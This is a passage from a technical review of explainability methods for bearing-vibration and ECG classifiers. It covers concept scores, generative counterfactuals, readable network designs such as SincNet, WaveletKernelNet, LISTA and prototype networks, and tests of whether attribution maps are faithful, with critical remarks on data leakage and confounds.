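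The scores also come from the layer just before the output. If the network's last step is a plain weighted sum, the slope of the class score (before its conversion into a probability) is the same for every recording. Each concept vector then gives a TCAV score of either 0% or 100%, so an average of 80% means that eight of the ten vectors pointed in a direction that raises the class score, not that 80 of the 100 recordings responded. Ten random directions would average 80% or more about once in 18 attempts. The study compares its scores with 50%, but comparing them with scores from random directions would show how unusual 80% is for each network.

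### When the simulation differs from the machine

The simulated impacts within a signal are all equally strong. This is reasonable for an outer-ring fault, but the impacts from an inner-ring crack strengthen and weaken with each turn of the shaft. In the running example, this variation produces side peaks at 110 and 160 Hz, which the simulated inner-ring concept lacks.

The low inner-ring score on Paderborn therefore has two possible causes. The network may not use the impact rate, as Decker and colleagues suggest, or it may respond to the real pattern of strong and weak impacts, which activates the layer differently from a series of equal impacts. The separability check cannot distinguish these causes because both of its sets of signals are simulated.

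An engineer could test the match by running the linear classifier on real recordings with known faults. If it puts real inner-ring faults on the side without the concept, the vector does not describe them. An engineer could also make the examples from real recordings, using the envelope transform from the same team's earlier bearing study to remove the 135 Hz component and rebuild the signal. The original and rebuilt signals would serve as examples with and without the concept, and both would keep the machine's own noise and ringing. Decker and colleagues propose a more detailed simulation, which would help only with the differences that somebody thinks to include.

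### The smallest change that alters a diagnosis

A concept test answers only the questions that an engineer thinks of asking. A counterfactual explanation starts from the signal instead, and looks for the smallest realistic change that would have led to a different diagnosis. The usual recipe is to find an altered input x′ that minimises

loss(f(x′), target) + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term is small when the classifier gives the desired answer, and the second keeps x′ close to the original x.

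With two measured features, the result is easy to read. The toy SVM labels the recording with kurtosis 1 and amplitude 1 as faulty. The nearest point on the boundary has kurtosis of about 0.94 and amplitude of about 0.83, so a slightly weaker fault signal would have made the label "healthy". The SVM wrongly labels the recording with kurtosis 1 and amplitude 5 as healthy, and the smallest change that would flip this label is lowering the amplitude to about 4.4. The explanation would read "with a weaker fault signal, this bearing would count as faulty", which an engineer would recognise as a defect in the classifier.

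In *Interpretable ECG analysis for myocardial infarction detection through counterfactuals* (2025), Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues applied the idea to ECG features measured in healthy people and heart-attack patients. They drew the altered features back onto the ECG, and two cardiologists evaluated the results.

On a raw signal, this method tends to produce changes that no engineer can use. The smallest change that moves the score is usually a faint adjustment to many of the signal's thousands of samples at once, and it doesn't resemble any physical change. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Case Western and Paderborn vibration signals, altering them until ten networks gave an average fault probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Every attempt succeeded, with an average error of less than one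 percentage point.

They also trained a generator network to do the same job. The direct method changed the samples about half as much as the generator did, but it altered the signal's jaggedness, measured by the jumps between neighbouring samples, roughly two to three times as much. One would expect this from many small adjustments. Alavi and colleagues measured realism only by closeness to the original signal and left a check of the envelope spectrum to future work.

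Their purpose was to make borderline signals, which are rare in bearing data, rather than to explain a diagnosis. The signals would also make poor explanations because each window has only 256 samples, or 4 milliseconds at Paderborn's sampling rate. Impacts from an outer-ring fault at 1,500 rpm come 13 milliseconds apart, so no change within one window could show an engineer that the impact rate mattered.

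Counterfactuals are rarer for machine signals than for ECGs. Most of the earlier machinery work that Alavi and colleagues cite uses them to train better classifiers, for example when labelled faults are scarce. Their own study used only vibration, although the Paderborn recordings include motor current.

### Altering an ECG with a generative model

Researchers on ECGs avoid faint, meaningless changes by searching among signals that a generative model can produce. Such a model learns from many recordings to build a signal from a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, call their version GCX. Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, set out the steps of a closely related system:

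1. Train a generator on 300,000 ECGs, together with a second network that tries to tell its output from real recordings.
2. Train an encoder that finds the latent vector from which the generator can best rebuild a given ECG.
3. Feed the rebuilt ECG to the classifier and trace the slope of its score back through the generator to the latent vector.
4. Move the vector a small step in the direction that favours the target diagnosis, rebuild the ECG and repeat.

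The search does not penalize distance from the original ECG. The altered ECG stays similar only because the search starts from the original and takes a limited number of steps, so the result may not be the smallest change.

CoFE altered 1,000 ECGs to raise the output of two networks, one that detects atrial fibrillation and one that estimates blood potassium:

| Network | Measurement | Original average | Altered average |
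|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Height of the P wave | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | Variation in time between beats | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | Height of the T wave | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | Width of the QRS complex | 96 ms | 122 ms |

All four changes match the textbook signs of atrial fibrillation and high potassium. They are also more specific than a heat map. For the potassium network, a heat map marked the T wave but did not show whether a taller or flatter one would raise the estimate. For atrial fibrillation, a heat map did not show the irregular rhythm.

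The GCX study includes a test with known answers. Jang and colleagues trained six networks that each measure one quantity, such as the height of the T wave or the PR interval. When they altered an ECG to raise or lower a network's output, the corresponding quantity in the ECG rose or fell with it.

For potassium and atrial fibrillation, the team compared the altered ECGs with textbook signs and used paired t-tests to confirm that the measurements had changed. These tests measure whether a change is consistent across patients, but they don't assess whether a cardiologist would find the ECG realistic. No panel of independent clinicians rated the ECGs, and all seven authors founded or work for the company that developed the method. The altered ECGs also lacked some known effects of high potassium, such as a slow heartbeat.

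*Interpretable ECG classification via a query-based latent space traversal (qLST)* (Vessies, Vadgama and colleagues, 2021) trains a small network to make the change in one step. The user chooses a probability q, and the network computes how far to move the latent vector so that the classifier's output approaches q. Setting q to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1 gives a series of ECGs in which a disease gradually appears. Training penalises differences from the rebuilt original, with a weight of 25 × (1 − |q − current probability|). The weight is largest when q equals the current probability and falls to zero when one is 0 and the other is 1.

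They trained their generative model on 864,051 ECGs. In the series for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault in the ventricles, the QRS complex widened and the T wave grew. In the series for first-degree heart block, the PR interval lengthened, which is how doctors define the condition. Medical professionals checked whether the ECGs were realistic and showed the known signs, but the paper gives no ratings.

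In one ECG with a large P wave, the method could not raise the probability of atrial fibrillation above 0.4, because it shrank the wave without removing it. The input was also a single averaged beat per patient, so neither the classifier nor the explanation could include an irregular rhythm. In another case, the classifier missed a right bundle branch block that a physician had diagnosed. In the altered ECG, the S wave, the last part of the QRS complex, was higher in lead V1, a known sign of the condition. Vessies and colleagues conclude that the classifier missed the diagnosis because this sign was not visible in the original.

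### Changes that come from the generator

The main objection to these methods is that a plausible change in the signal may come from the generative model rather than the classifier. In patients with high potassium, tall T waves and wide QRS complexes often occur together. A generator trained on such patients may therefore widen the QRS complex whenever it raises the T wave, even if the classifier responds only to the T wave.

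*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* shows that many features can change together. When its generative model increases a patient's age, the PR interval lengthens, the QRS complex becomes wider and lower, and the heart's electrical axis shifts to the left. These are real effects of age in the population, but a classifier could estimate age from any one of them alone.

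Changing one feature at a time in the original ECG would separate the two contributions. The table uses the averages from CoFE with invented outputs for a classifier that measures only the T wave:

| ECG | T wave | QRS complex | Estimated potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 mV | 96 ms | 4.3 mmol/L |
| Altered by the generator | 0.58 mV | 122 ms | 6.5 mmol/L |
| Original with a taller T wave only | 0.58 mV | 96 ms | 6.5 mmol/L |
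| Original with a wider QRS complex only | 0.18 mV | 122 ms | 4.3 mmol/L |

A doctor who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses a sign that it ignores. The check has a drawback, since an ECG with one feature changed may be as unnatural as the impossible combinations that SHAP creates. The six single-quantity networks in the GCX study offer another check. If raising the output of the T-wave network also widens the QRS complex, the generator probably caused the extra change.

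The generator can also hide a classifier's reliance on artefacts. Jang and colleagues note that such reliance may produce altered ECGs that contradict medical knowledge, which would warn the doctor. This warning depends on the generator being able to produce the artefact. If a network has learned to detect a 50 Hz hum and the generator learned from clean recordings, the search cannot add or remove the hum. It will change the score through other features that have small effects, and the result may look like a textbook case. A first test is to compare the classifier's scores for the original signal and for the rebuilt signal before any alteration. A large difference means that the rebuilding has removed something the classifier uses.

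*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) places counterfactuals above heat maps on a six-level scale of explanations for ECGs, but notes that the reliability of counterfactuals depends on the generative model. The paper does not test any counterfactual method. Prototype networks compare a case with learned examples instead of an altered signal, but they need a classifier built for the purpose.

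Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe software that alters an image until the classifier's label changes. A person or a more reliable model then judges whether the true sign has changed too. If it has not, the classifier has responded to some other feature, so the software adds the image to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. In one test, a classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women, and some attempts to remove the blond hair from a picture of a woman produced a blond man. The judge can still accept a misleading image if the software changes the true sign and the other feature together.

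For bearings, the fault frequency could be used to check an altered signal. If the alteration changes a network's label from "outer-ring fault" to "healthy", an engineer can compute the envelope spectrum of the altered signal and see whether the 90 Hz fault peak is gone. If the peak is still there, the network changed its label for another reason. The signal would have to be long enough to contain many impacts.

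## Classifiers designed to be readable

The methods described so far explain classifiers that are already trained. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against this practice in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wrote that when a wrong decision can do serious harm, people should use a model they can read directly, so that the explanation is the calculation itself.

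A post-hoc explanation, such as a set of rules extracted from an SVM, cannot match the classifier everywhere, because one that did would be the classifier itself. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. When a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the engineer also has to check both the classifier and the explanation.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. If many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. She makes this claim mainly for data whose features are already meaningful, and she accepts that a readable model can take more expertise and computing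 time to build.

### Filters set by two numbers

The first layer of a CNN normally learns every weight of every filter, so a filter can take any shape. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, allowed only band-pass filters, which let through a single range of frequencies:

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

n is the sample number, and f₁ and f₂ are frequencies as fractions of the sampling rate. The first term lets through frequencies below f₂, and subtracting the second removes those below f₁. Training adjusts only these two cut-offs in each filter, so the network's 80 filters of 251 samples have 160 adjustable numbers, where an ordinary layer would have 20,080.

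An engineer can convert the trained cut-offs into hertz. At 64,000 samples a second, cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.05 mean the filter passes 2,560 to 3,200 Hz. If the machine rings in that band, the filter performs the first step of envelope analysis.

Ravanelli and Bengio trained their network to recognise people by their voices. The summed frequency responses of its trained filters had three clear peaks: one at the pitch of the voice, one near 500 Hz and one between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where important resonances of the vocal tract lie. An ordinary CNN's filters showed no clear peaks at those resonances. On 462 speakers, the restricted network misclassified 0.85% of sentences and the ordinary CNN 1.65%. On 2,484 speakers, the error rates were 0.96% and 1.00%. The training and test sentences came from the same speakers, which suits recognising individuals, but training and testing on the same bearings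 would be data leakage in a bearing study.

The readable layer feeds two ordinary convolutional layers and three layers of 2,048 units, which are as opaque as before and also set the strength of each filter's output. The cut-offs therefore show which bands reach the later layers, but not which diagnosis a band supports or whether the network uses it. For a bearing, they would not show the fault frequency either, because even a filter of 251 samples is much shorter than the gap between blows.

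Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, brought the idea to machines, using wavelets, short waves that die away. One version uses the Morlet wavelet, where C is a constant:

ψ(t) = (C/√s) exp(−(t − u)²/2s²) cos(5(t − u)/s)

Training adjusts the scale s and the position u. The cosine completes 5/(2πs) cycles a second, so a wavelet with s = 0.265 milliseconds oscillates at 3,000 Hz. Another version uses the Laplace wavelet, which starts abruptly and then decays, much as a machine does after a blow. The team compared these with an ordinary CNN and with a network whose filters use the sine function:

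| Data | Ordinary CNN | Laplace | Morlet | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing, seven conditions | 89.59% | 99.91% | 92.85% | 86.72% |
| Helical gear, seven conditions | 83.45% | 97.59% | 95.15% | 77.21% |
| Aircraft-engine gear, 500 rpm | 80.58% | 98.85% | 87.48% | 86.41% |
| Aircraft-engine gear, 2,000 rpm | 94.58% | 98.65% | 97.98% | 88.92% |
| Aircraft-engine gear, 3,900 rpm | 91.97% | 99.42% | 94.89% | 81.49% |

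The Laplace network is the most accurate in all five tests, and the sine network is less accurate than the ordinary CNN in four of them. A restriction apparently improves accuracy if it suits the signal and reduces it otherwise.

The size of the gain is doubtful. Li and colleagues cut recordings into short pieces and divided them at random between training and test sets, so both sets contained pieces of the same recordings. An ordinary filter can learn the Laplace shape, so the CNN's lower scores reflect difficulty in training that small network. The CNN's accuracy on the bearings also varied more over 20 runs than the wavelet networks' did.

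The readable layer holds 200 of the network's 45,301 parameters. A filter in that layer can isolate a narrow frequency band only if it is long enough. In the bearing test, the filters were 16 samples long, or 0.17 milliseconds at 96,000 samples a second. That is half a cycle of a 3,000 Hz ringing, which is too short to isolate a narrow band near 3,000 Hz, whatever scale training had chosen. Li and colleagues show the trained waveforms, but they do not convert the scales into frequencies and compare them with the frequencies at which the test rig rings.

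### Layers that are steps of a known calculation

The second design starts from an algorithm that engineers already understand and turns its steps into the layers of a network. The usual choice is sparse coding, which describes a signal x as a sum of a few stored patterns. The patterns are the columns of a table D, and the list z holds the amount of each one. The algorithm looks for the z that minimises

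½‖x − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is small when the patterns rebuild the signal well, and the second penalises the use of many patterns. An algorithm called ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) solves the problem by repeating one step:

z ← h(z − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dz − x))

It compares the rebuilt signal with the real one and adjusts the amounts to reduce the difference, with the constant L limiting the size of the adjustment. The threshold h then moves every amount towards zero by α/L and sets the smallest ones to zero.

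In an invented example, pattern A is a fast-decaying burst, pattern B is a similar burst that decays more slowly, and the signal is twice pattern A. The patterns' overlap (dot product) is 0.5, L is 1.5 and α is 0.3.

| | Amount of A | Amount of B |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| After step 2 | 1.36 | 0.24 |
| After step 3 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| After step 4 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Final answer | 1.70 | 0 |

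B gets some credit at first because it resembles A, but the later steps remove that credit because A already accounts for the signal. An engineer can draw both patterns, read the amount of each, and check the answer by rebuilding the signal from them.

*Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) describes how researchers turned ISTA into a network called LISTA, or learned ISTA, in which each layer performs one step. *LISTA-Transformer Model Based on Sparse Coding and Attention Mechanism* (2026) uses the same layer for fault diagnosis:

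z ← h(W x + S z)

If W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L, this is the ISTA step. In the example, the entry of S that links A to B is −1/3, so A's presence counts against B because the two overlap. LISTA instead learns W and S without these constraints to get better results. There may then be no D that matches both, in which case the engineer can no longer interpret the −1/3 or rebuild the signal. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) lists as a drawback that the learned weights may be harder to interpret than the original steps, in which every part has a physical meaning.

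The method was originally developed for speed, and LISTA reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA. Fault-diagnosis researchers also use it for readability. The 2024 survey of interpretable fault diagnosis by Chen and colleagues describes several such networks, including CISTA-Net, LGSC-Net and NISTA-Net. The survey calls them interpretable because of how their designers derived them, and does not compare their accuracy with that of an unrestricted CNN.

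Deriving a network from sparse coding does not by itself make it readable. According to the survey, the work on LGSC-Net shows that a threshold that also removes negative amounts is equivalent to a rectifier with a constant, max(0, u − θ). An ordinary CNN layer has this form too, so it can also be interpreted as one step of sparse coding that starts from z = 0. An unrolled network is readable when an engineer can recognise its patterns and use them to rebuild the signal, and unconstrained training can destroy this property. The layers that turn z into a diagnosis still need a separate explanation.

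### Diagnosis by resemblance

An SVM also diagnoses by comparison with stored cases, but its support vectors make poor examples, because there may be hundreds of them and they tend to lie near the boundary between the classes. A prototype network uses a small number of cases that are meant to be typical. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, built one for ECGs:

1. A CNN converts the ECG into learned features.
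2. Each diagnosis has its own prototypes, which are lists of learned features. Training moves them so that an ECG lies close to a prototype of its own diagnosis and far from those of unrelated diagnoses.
3. The software replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar real training ECG that has the same diagnosis.
4. For a new ECG, the network computes the cosine similarity to each prototype, which depends on the angle between the two lists of features.
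5. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each diagnosis.

A cardiologist can then see the stored ECG that contributed most to a diagnosis. This explanation is faithful in one respect, because the score is a sum of similarities to the stored ECGs.

Two physicians sorted the 71 diagnoses by the kind of evidence each requires. For 16 rhythm disorders and three conditions that affect the whole trace, a prototype covers the full ten-second recording. For the other 52, which depend on the shape of the waves, a prototype covers about 0.94 seconds and slides along the recording.

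The similarity is hard to interpret because the network computes it from learned features without names. The doctor sees two ECGs side by side without knowing what makes them alike. At 75 beats a minute, a beat lasts 0.8 seconds, so even the shorter prototypes contain a whole beat, and a match does not show whether the ST segment or the T wave was responsible. Similarly, a bearing network might match a new recording to a stored faulty one because both contain the power-supply hum, while the engineer sees two similar rows of bursts and accepts the match.

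Sethi and colleagues used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients. They followed its published division into ten parts, which keeps each patient's recordings together, and trained the network on eight parts, validated it on one and tested it on one. They describe its macro AUROC as competitive with that of the best unrestricted networks. Two physicians rated the prototypes as clear and representative of their diagnoses, which shows that the examples are plausible but not that the network compares ECGs with them as a doctor would.

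### Sums of separate curves

For a short list of measured features, the most readable design is an additive model:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Each g is a curve that shows how one feature changes the score, regardless of the others' values. An engineer who plotted the curves would notice a defect like the toy SVM's before a severe fault occurred. A linear classifier is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are additive if each tree uses only one feature. If a tree combines several features, the effect of one depends on the others, and the separate curves no longer describe the model.

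*Multi-Source Diagnosis of Bearing Faults Using Interpretable Boosted Trees* (Fernández-Temprano, Astorgano-Antón and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how loosely researchers use the word "interpretable". It diagnoses faults from motor current and vibration with XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, and explains the results afterwards with SHAP. The model for current and vibration ran for 1,000 rounds, and XGBoost adds one tree per class in each round, so with six classes the model can contain 6,000 trees. Nobody could read that many trees directly, so SHAP gives a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model.

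They wore out a single bearing by adding abrasive powder to its grease in five stages, and kept ten recordings of each of its six states, from healthy to completely broken. The features were 13 statistics, such as the mean, variance and kurtosis, for each phase of the current and each direction of vibration. They trained on 48 recordings, tested on the other 12, and repeated this 20 times, which gives 240 test predictions.

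| Classifier, using current and vibration | Error | Mistakes in 240 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.4% | 1 |
| CNN with attention | 3.3% | 8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 3.7% | 9 |
| Single decision tree | 8.7% | 21 |
| SVM | 14.6% | 35 |

Linear discriminant analysis, which gives each class a weighted sum of the features, is an additive model and made only one more mistake than the CNN. This fits Rudin's argument, but the evidence is weak. The study found no significant difference between XGBoost's one mistake and the six it made with current alone, so a gap of one or even seven mistakes may be due to chance. The training and test data also both included recordings of the same bearing in the same state.

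The XGBoost model that used only current may have relied on a shortcut, even though its features were named. Its most influential feature was the mean current in one phase, which Fernández-Temprano and colleagues interpret as a sign that the worn bearing had made the motor's magnetic field uneven. But an alternating current averages close to zero over whole cycles, and a small offset could also come from a current sensor whose zero point drifted between recording sessions. Each state of wear had its own session, so the data are consistent with either cause.

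Features based on fault frequencies did much worse here. With 903 amplitudes from the current spectrum, XGBoost's error was 41.6%, compared with 2.5% using the current statistics. The abrasive had damaged the whole bearing instead of making one crack, so the balls had no single point to strike at a regular rate.

### Whether restrictions cost accuracy

Critics of readable designs concede that the explanations are more stable but say that the classifiers perform worse. According to Chen and colleagues' 2024 survey, a model limited to interpretable features may learn less, a model built on one physical principle may fail when noise or operating conditions change, and a wavelet network may miss compound faults because someone has to choose the wavelet's shape in advance. Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*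 that methods tied to one type of model are more interpretable but hard to scale up.

This objection is partly right. If an unrestricted network can imitate the restricted one, its best possible fit to the training data is necessarily at least as good. But a plant needs a classifier that works on other bearings, and a restriction can help by making it harder to learn the peculiarities of the training bearings. Learning those peculiarities can raise the score on a leaky test, so such a test can make the unrestricted network look better than it is. In Vieira and colleagues' simulation, leakage reversed the ranking of two classifiers.

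In their tests on unseen bearings, a CNN did best on two data sets and a random forest with measured features did best on the third. The results therefore don't justify assuming that a network applied to the signal will win, as Rudin's critics might, or that measured features will always be enough, as Rudin's supporters might. Even with readable inputs, a random forest is hard to read because it combines the votes of many trees. The study did not include wavelet, unrolled or prototype networks, so it doesn't show how they would do on new bearings.

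The medical comparisons are closer to a fair test. ProtoECGNet was competitive on patients who were not in its training data, and MedicalPatchNet, the patch-by-patch chest X-ray network, nearly matched an unrestricted CNN. Readability reduced performance only slightly in both cases, but both networks still use learned features internally.

Ordinary prototype networks are hard to extend, because a new set of diagnoses requires new prototypes and a large labelled data set. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by learning prototypes from unlabelled ECGs, then assigning them to the diagnoses of a new task and replacing them with real examples. Across six ECG data sets, it outperformed prototype networks trained with labels when labelled data were scarce, with as few as 256 examples. With further training it also did better on the full data sets, and raters preferred its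 explanations.

The method's first stage trains the network to give similar outputs for two ECGs of the same patient and different outputs for ECGs of different patients, so the network risks learning stable patient traits that are unrelated to disease. Sharing prototypes between classes can also make them harder to understand. Song and colleagues cite a user study in which a network with shared prototypes was significantly less interpretable than one with separate prototypes for each class.

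### Physical parts and physical reasoning

Researchers often call a network "physics-informed" if it contains wavelets, fault frequencies or other engineering knowledge, but the trained network may not use that knowledge to reach a diagnosis. The Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet), which a different team, Chen and colleagues, presented in 2026 as "physically verifiable", shows how hard this is to check.

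DENet predicts both a label and the frequency of the fault in hertz. It is trained to predict the theoretical fault frequency, or the shaft rate if the bearing is healthy. An engineer can compare the predicted frequency with the theoretical value for the diagnosed fault. For example, an outer-ring diagnosis on a Paderborn bearing at 1,500 rpm should come with a prediction near 76.3 Hz.

The extra output did not reduce accuracy. DENet's default network reached 98.68% accuracy on the Paderborn data, compared with 98.52% without the additions, and with three other networks the difference was at most 0.17 points. Data leakage affects all these scores. The team cut the recordings into 1,024-sample segments, each overlapping the next by half, and divided the segments between training, validation and testing, so all three sets contain the same bearings.

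Diagnoses were wrong more often when the predicted frequency was far from the theoretical value. The error rate was 0.03% when the two were within 5 Hz of each other and 15.31% when they were more than 20 Hz apart. The network's ordinary confidence score detected mistakes slightly better than the frequency did, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.970, but the frequency also helped identify mistakes among high-confidence diagnoses. Among diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, 7 of the 905 with a deviation above 10 Hz were wrong, compared with 7 of the other 15,960.

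The check fails for the most serious mistakes, which are missed faults. In one run, the network labelled 182 faulty segments as healthy. On such segments, the predicted frequency tends to move to the shaft rate, the expected value for a healthy bearing. Both outputs come from the same learned features, so when those features don't capture a fault, the label and the frequency can both be wrong and still agree.

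The network also cannot get the frequency by measuring the time between blows. A segment lasts 16 milliseconds and blows at 76.3 Hz come 13.1 milliseconds apart, so about four in five segments contain only one blow. Yet the average error for outer-ring faults was only 1.26 Hz. Chen and colleagues presume that the network relies instead on the shape of the signal, such as how fast the ringing dies away. At a single speed, it could recognise the type of fault and give the matching frequency.

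They tried to prevent this by stretching or compressing training segments in time and scaling the target frequency to match. But this also changes the pitch of the ringing, which in a real machine stays roughly the same when the speed changes. The network could therefore learn to recognise the fault and adjust that fault's usual frequency according to the pitch, without using the rate of the blows. On a second data set with three shaft speeds, the average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best fixed guess per fault type, so the network does use some information about speed.

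To test for physical reasoning, an engineer would have to change the spacing of the blows without changing their ringing, and check whether the predicted frequency changes to match. The segments would also have to be longer. A 100-millisecond segment would contain seven or eight blows from the outer-ring fault, enough for the network to measure their rate.

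## Testing whether an explanation is true to the classifier

A heat map scores every sample of a recording, but nobody knows the right scores for a network trained on real recordings. Researchers therefore test heat maps indirectly. They compare maps from different methods, retrain the network to see whether its map stays the same, randomize its weights to see whether the map changes, or alter the samples the map marks to see whether the diagnosis gets worse. They can also build artificial signals, where they know which samples show the fault or disease.

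Arends and colleagues ran all of these tests on ECG networks except the one with artificial signals. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients and nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, first-degree heart block and left bundle branch block. For each diagnosis, they trained ten CNNs from different random starting weights to give a yes-or-no answer, making 90 networks in total. The input was a single averaged heartbeat in eight leads. On patients kept out of training, the average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 attribution methods to the networks and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

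### Agreement between methods

For each ECG, the team computed the correlation between the maps from every pair of methods. A correlation of 1 means two maps have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated. Methods with similar formulas sometimes agreed closely. For example, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, which both average slopes between a reference and the input, had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between methods from different families were all low.

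The agreement of 0.96 is weak evidence that either map is right, because two nearly identical calculations would agree even if both misrepresented the network. Low agreement doesn't prove an error either. In the earlier example of a burst with a faint hum, the plain gradient and the product of sample and slope gave different scores, and both were correct for what they compute. A cardiologist can therefore use an agreement test to find out whether the choice of method affects which part of the ECG seems to matter, but not to decide which method to use.

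### Stability across retrained networks

Next, Arends and colleagues compared the maps each method produced for the ten networks trained on the same diagnosis. The average correlation between maps was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM was the least stable, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad was the most stable, at 0.82. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

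An unstable map may still be faithful. Suppose an engineer trains two networks on the same bearing data, and one learns to detect the 90 impacts a second while the other learns the pitch of the ringing. Both label every recording correctly, but faithful maps of the two should differ. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that training from different starting points can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. They also cite the principle that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same map. However, ten networks with similar AUROCs do not give the same output for every input, so the principle does not determine whether their maps should match.

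To find out, the engineer could filter the ringing out of the recordings and run both networks again. If only one network's score falls, the networks rely on different signs. If both respond alike to this and every other change the engineer tries, but their maps still differ, the explanation method is the more likely cause of the difference.

Whatever the cause, instability is a problem for anyone who uses maps to discover new signs of a disease, because a sign found with one trained network might not appear when the network is retrained.

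### Randomising the weights

High stability can also mislead, because a program that ignored the network and coloured the QRS complex in every ECG would have a perfect stability score. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this, which replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) summarises the results of such checks, which showed that some methods for images can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it was trained on.

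Arends and colleagues randomised one layer after another, from the output towards the input. To save computing time, they did this for only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original maps fell for every method within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUROC. For most methods it ended near zero, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even with all the layers randomised.

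The remaining similarity must come from something other than training. The randomised network still has the same layers and receives the same ECG, and both can shape a map. For example, samples at the ends of a recording usually feed into fewer filter positions than samples in the middle, so their slopes tend to be smaller whatever the weights are. Such effects may also account for part of SmoothGrad's stability score of 0.82. A fairer measure of stability would be how much more two trained networks' maps resemble each other than they resemble a random network's map.

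Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM's maps lost nearly all their correlation, so they depend on the weights, but they could still mark the wrong part of the signal.

### Altering the highest-scored samples

If a map marks the samples that a network relies on, altering those samples should make the network's diagnoses worse. Arends and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Rank all the samples of an ECG by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign.
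2. Replace the top 1% with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little random noise.
3. Run the network again and measure its AUROC.
4. Repeat with the next 1%, until 30% of the input has changed.

| Method that chose the samples | AUROC after altering 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLiftSHAP | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
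| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Altering the samples that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while altering those that Grad-CAM ranked highest had little effect. SmoothGrad had the best results for stability and for altered inputs, but it failed the randomisation check that Grad-CAM passed. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have recommended either method, depending on the test.

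### Scattered points or one block

Part of the gap between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM may come from the shape of the altered region. Grad-CAM marks broad stretches, so altering its top 30% erases long pieces of the heartbeat, while gradient maps tend to be more scattered. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, measured how much the scores jump from one moment to the next, and gradient-based methods had the most jumps overall.

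Replacing scattered samples by interpolation can leave the signal almost unchanged. If a machine rings at 3,000 Hz and a sensor takes 64,000 samples a second, a peak with a height of 1 has neighbours of about 0.96, so replacing it with their average barely changes the signal. Interpolating across a block of samples instead draws a nearly straight line, which removes the ringing. At 12,000 samples a second, however, the same ringing has only four samples per cycle and the neighbours of a peak are zero, so replacing even scattered peaks destroys the ringing.

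Evidence from images suggests that blocks do more damage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a finished heat map, or spreading its highest scores over the neighbouring pixels, lowered accuracy in most comparisons on a test of this kind. This made the maps seem more faithful, although neither step uses any information about the network. If ECGs behave the same way, Grad-CAM came last despite having an advantage.

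The added noise may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, though. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the unit was millivolts, that is more than twice the average height of the P waves in the CoFE study of atrial fibrillation. Replacing scattered samples spreads this noise over every wave in the beat, while replacing a block confines it to one stretch. The networks had also learned from averaged beats with little noise. The samples SmoothGrad picked may have been important to the networks, or the networks may simply be sensitive to noise everywhere.

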